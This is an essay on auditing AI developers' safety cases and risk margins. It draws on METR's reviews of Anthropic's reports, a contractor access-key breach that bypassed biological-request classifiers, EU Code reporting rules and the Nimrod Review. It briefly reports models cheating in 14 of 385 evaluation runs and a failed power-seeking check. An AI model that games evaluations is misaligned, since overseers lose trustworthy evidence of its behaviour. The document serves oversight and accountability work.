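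METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, though it saw only summaries of them. Selective follow-up can bias a result even without pressure, because it gives only people on one side a chance to change their minds. It would have been fairer to also question some of the 11 people whose first answers supported the conclusion.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. The introduction described the survey as a main input into ruling the capability in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and either a "below 1%" option or a free choice of percentage.

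On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model was automating research in an important field. The rating may well be correct, but Anthropic's published evidence did not show how much room for error there was.

These reviews are also incomplete. METR did not examine the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement can't support Anthropic's rating for those risks.

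### Comparing a rating with what happened

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. Its February report did not account for the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models, and the classifiers were not running on those platforms.

The seventh step requires this kind of comparison, and the error was in the dangerous direction. Both ratings are words rather than numbers, so nobody can calculate the size of the error or correct Anthropic's next estimate by the same amount.

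A second failure on the same platforms shows which quantities a developer could record. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

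A safety case that cited only the 90 minutes would be misleading, because nearly all the exposure came before anyone at Anthropic knew. The hypothetical developer in the uplift model promises to correct its deployment within a month. An auditor should ask whether that month starts when the safeguard fails or when the developer finds out, and should compare both times with those in past incidents.

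Such comparisons require the developer to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. METR criticised Anthropic for offering few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Even with better predictions, a developer that releases a few major models a year will collect only a handful of comparisons for each factor. That is enough to reveal a large and repeated error, but not to show that a factor of 2 is reliable.

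### Redaction and control over publication

A developer has good reasons to keep some details from the public. A full account of how a safeguard works could help an attacker, and training details could help a competitor. But the margin may depend on the details that the developer withholds.

METR judges redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the developer's interests and the public's, and whether they affect any of its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions in both sabotage reports broadly reasonable. Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and marked each one. METR thought the company could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

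Besides the marked redactions, the public can't see information that Anthropic gave METR in private correspondence, and METR did not review whether each item belonged in the public report. In one case, an automated check for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of the model's training environments. Anthropic said its staff had done a basic review of these and found nothing that made them more worrying than the rest. Based on this and other private information, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on that.

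Recalculating the margin with one factor left out at a time could reduce this problem. If a developer redacts the strength of a safeguard, a reviewer with full access could publish the margin calculated without that safeguard. Readers would then know whether the conclusion depends on the safeguard without learning how it works. If the margin falls below 1, the reviewer could also explain what kind of evidence it saw.

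Reviewers also depend on developers for permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews but did not. Its pre-publication check of the sabotage review led to only one change: METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future checks to cover only redactions.

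A developer's power to block critical reviews can distort the published record even if it is never used, because readers can't tell whether the favourable reviews they see are typical. The developer also decides whether to invite a reviewer back, which gives the reviewer a reason to avoid a dispute. Someone other than the company's management could commission the review instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

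### What the EU Code requires developers to report

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office much of what an auditor would need. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a Model Report before a covered model goes on the market, and the report's contents match several steps of the procedure.

| Measure | What the developer reports | How an auditor could use it |
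|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | details of the safety margins, foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails, and how the developer decided to proceed | to list the factors and their expiry dates |
| 7.3 | risk estimates, relevant test results, elicitation methods, and a comparison of the risk with mitigations and with the model fully elicited | to recalculate the margin and separate out the credit for safeguards |
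| 7.4 | available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having none | to look for defeaters |
| 7.5 | developments that change the wider risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read | to find shared weaknesses and factors that may expire |
| 7.6 | updates, with a log of what changed and why | to compare past estimates with what happened |

Measure 7.2 is the most useful for auditing a stacked margin. If a condition the developer listed occurs, that is a reason to update the report under Measure 7.6. Serious incidents, near misses and better test methods can also require an update.

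For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. If progress speeds up, a capability buffer may not last that long, so the developer would have to notice the faster progress and update the report early.

The AI Office receives these reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version that includes the details of its margins. The public has no similar right to the full report, and the European Commission requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary.

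The AI Office may also receive too few raw samples at first to detect a problem. Developers must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 14 of 385 runs involved cheating. Five runs chosen at random from those 385 would have had about a 17% chance of including a run with cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need about 80 to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 3.6% of runs.

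The Code gives outside evaluators more freedom than METR had in one respect. Under Measure 3.5, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. If evaluators follow the rules on access and disclosure, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The measure entitles evaluators to test the model, but not to read the developer's calculations.

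The AI Office also needs staff to audit the margins. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and in 2025 they recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. A regulator without enough specialists could confirm that a report has a section on margins, but could not judge whether the margins are real.

### Scores for developers' frameworks

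An auditor can't calculate a margin without a threshold, and developers' frameworks rarely provide a usable one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. An implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine, and the company can lower it without anyone noticing.

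They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but copying would raise the score for risk analysis, which includes thresholds and margins, only to 39%. Some of the necessary methods may therefore not exist at any of the 12 companies. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing thresholds, so that when a model reaches a stated level of capability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness. An auditor could test both levels, but showing why the safeguards are enough for that capability would require a risk model.

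These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, led the earlier work that the benchmark comes from. The scores predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's framework of May 2026, so they are not a current ranking.

The study also found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured marginal risk, meaning their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. An auditor should therefore also recalculate any margin based on marginal risk against an absolute threshold.

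California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical margin is easier to enforce than a promise of an "appropriate" margin, so the law may discourage the precision an auditor needs unless regulators also demand specific commitments.

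### Paper safety and the Nimrod Review

A complete set of documents can hide an unsafe system. The Royal Air Force lost Nimrod aircraft XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, even though it had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

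The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how preparing the safety case became a "tick box" exercise, even though earlier incidents should have served as warnings. The review called the accident avoidable, and the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent it.

Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, told the nuclear industry in a speech that the failings of the military's safety cases included obscure language, too little input from operators, a starting assumption that the system was safe, and audits that looked only at process. An audit of a stacked margin could have the last of these failings. An auditor could confirm that a developer listed its factors, ran its tests and consulted its experts without discovering that the classifiers were switched off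 for some users.

The Nimrod's record also shows that experience is limited evidence of safety, because thirty years of flights can rule out a frequent fault more easily than a rare one. Weeks of public use without a major incident give similarly limited support to METR's view of Opus 4.6, although METR also had test results.

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI models could have the same flaw. People who try to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that confirms it, and Anthropic's survey about capabilities it did not expect to see is a mild example. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse researchers in the field of doing this deliberately, and credit them with rigorous tests.

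They propose that developers manage hazards throughout a model's life using a hazard log, which records each danger and could list who is responsible for reducing it. In their weapons example, a developer cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard and records the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk.

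This sequence would also make double counting easier to spot, because each measure has to address the risk that remains after the previous one. An auditor could ask how large that risk was at every stage. If the log had required a list of every place where people use a model, Anthropic would have had a better chance of noticing its contractors' platforms.

A safety margin alone doesn't satisfy British safety law, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer whose risk is a fifth of its threshold would still have to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard.

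There is less agreement about whether safety cases are the right format. The Nimrod Review recommended renaming them "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

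Some AI researchers have suggested writing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise this suggestion because the risk case was originally meant to replace the safety case. For a stacked margin, though, a separate opposing case would have a clear purpose. Whoever writes it could look for the smallest set of plausible errors that would bring the margin below 1, and the developer would have to give evidence that those errors are unlikely to occur together.
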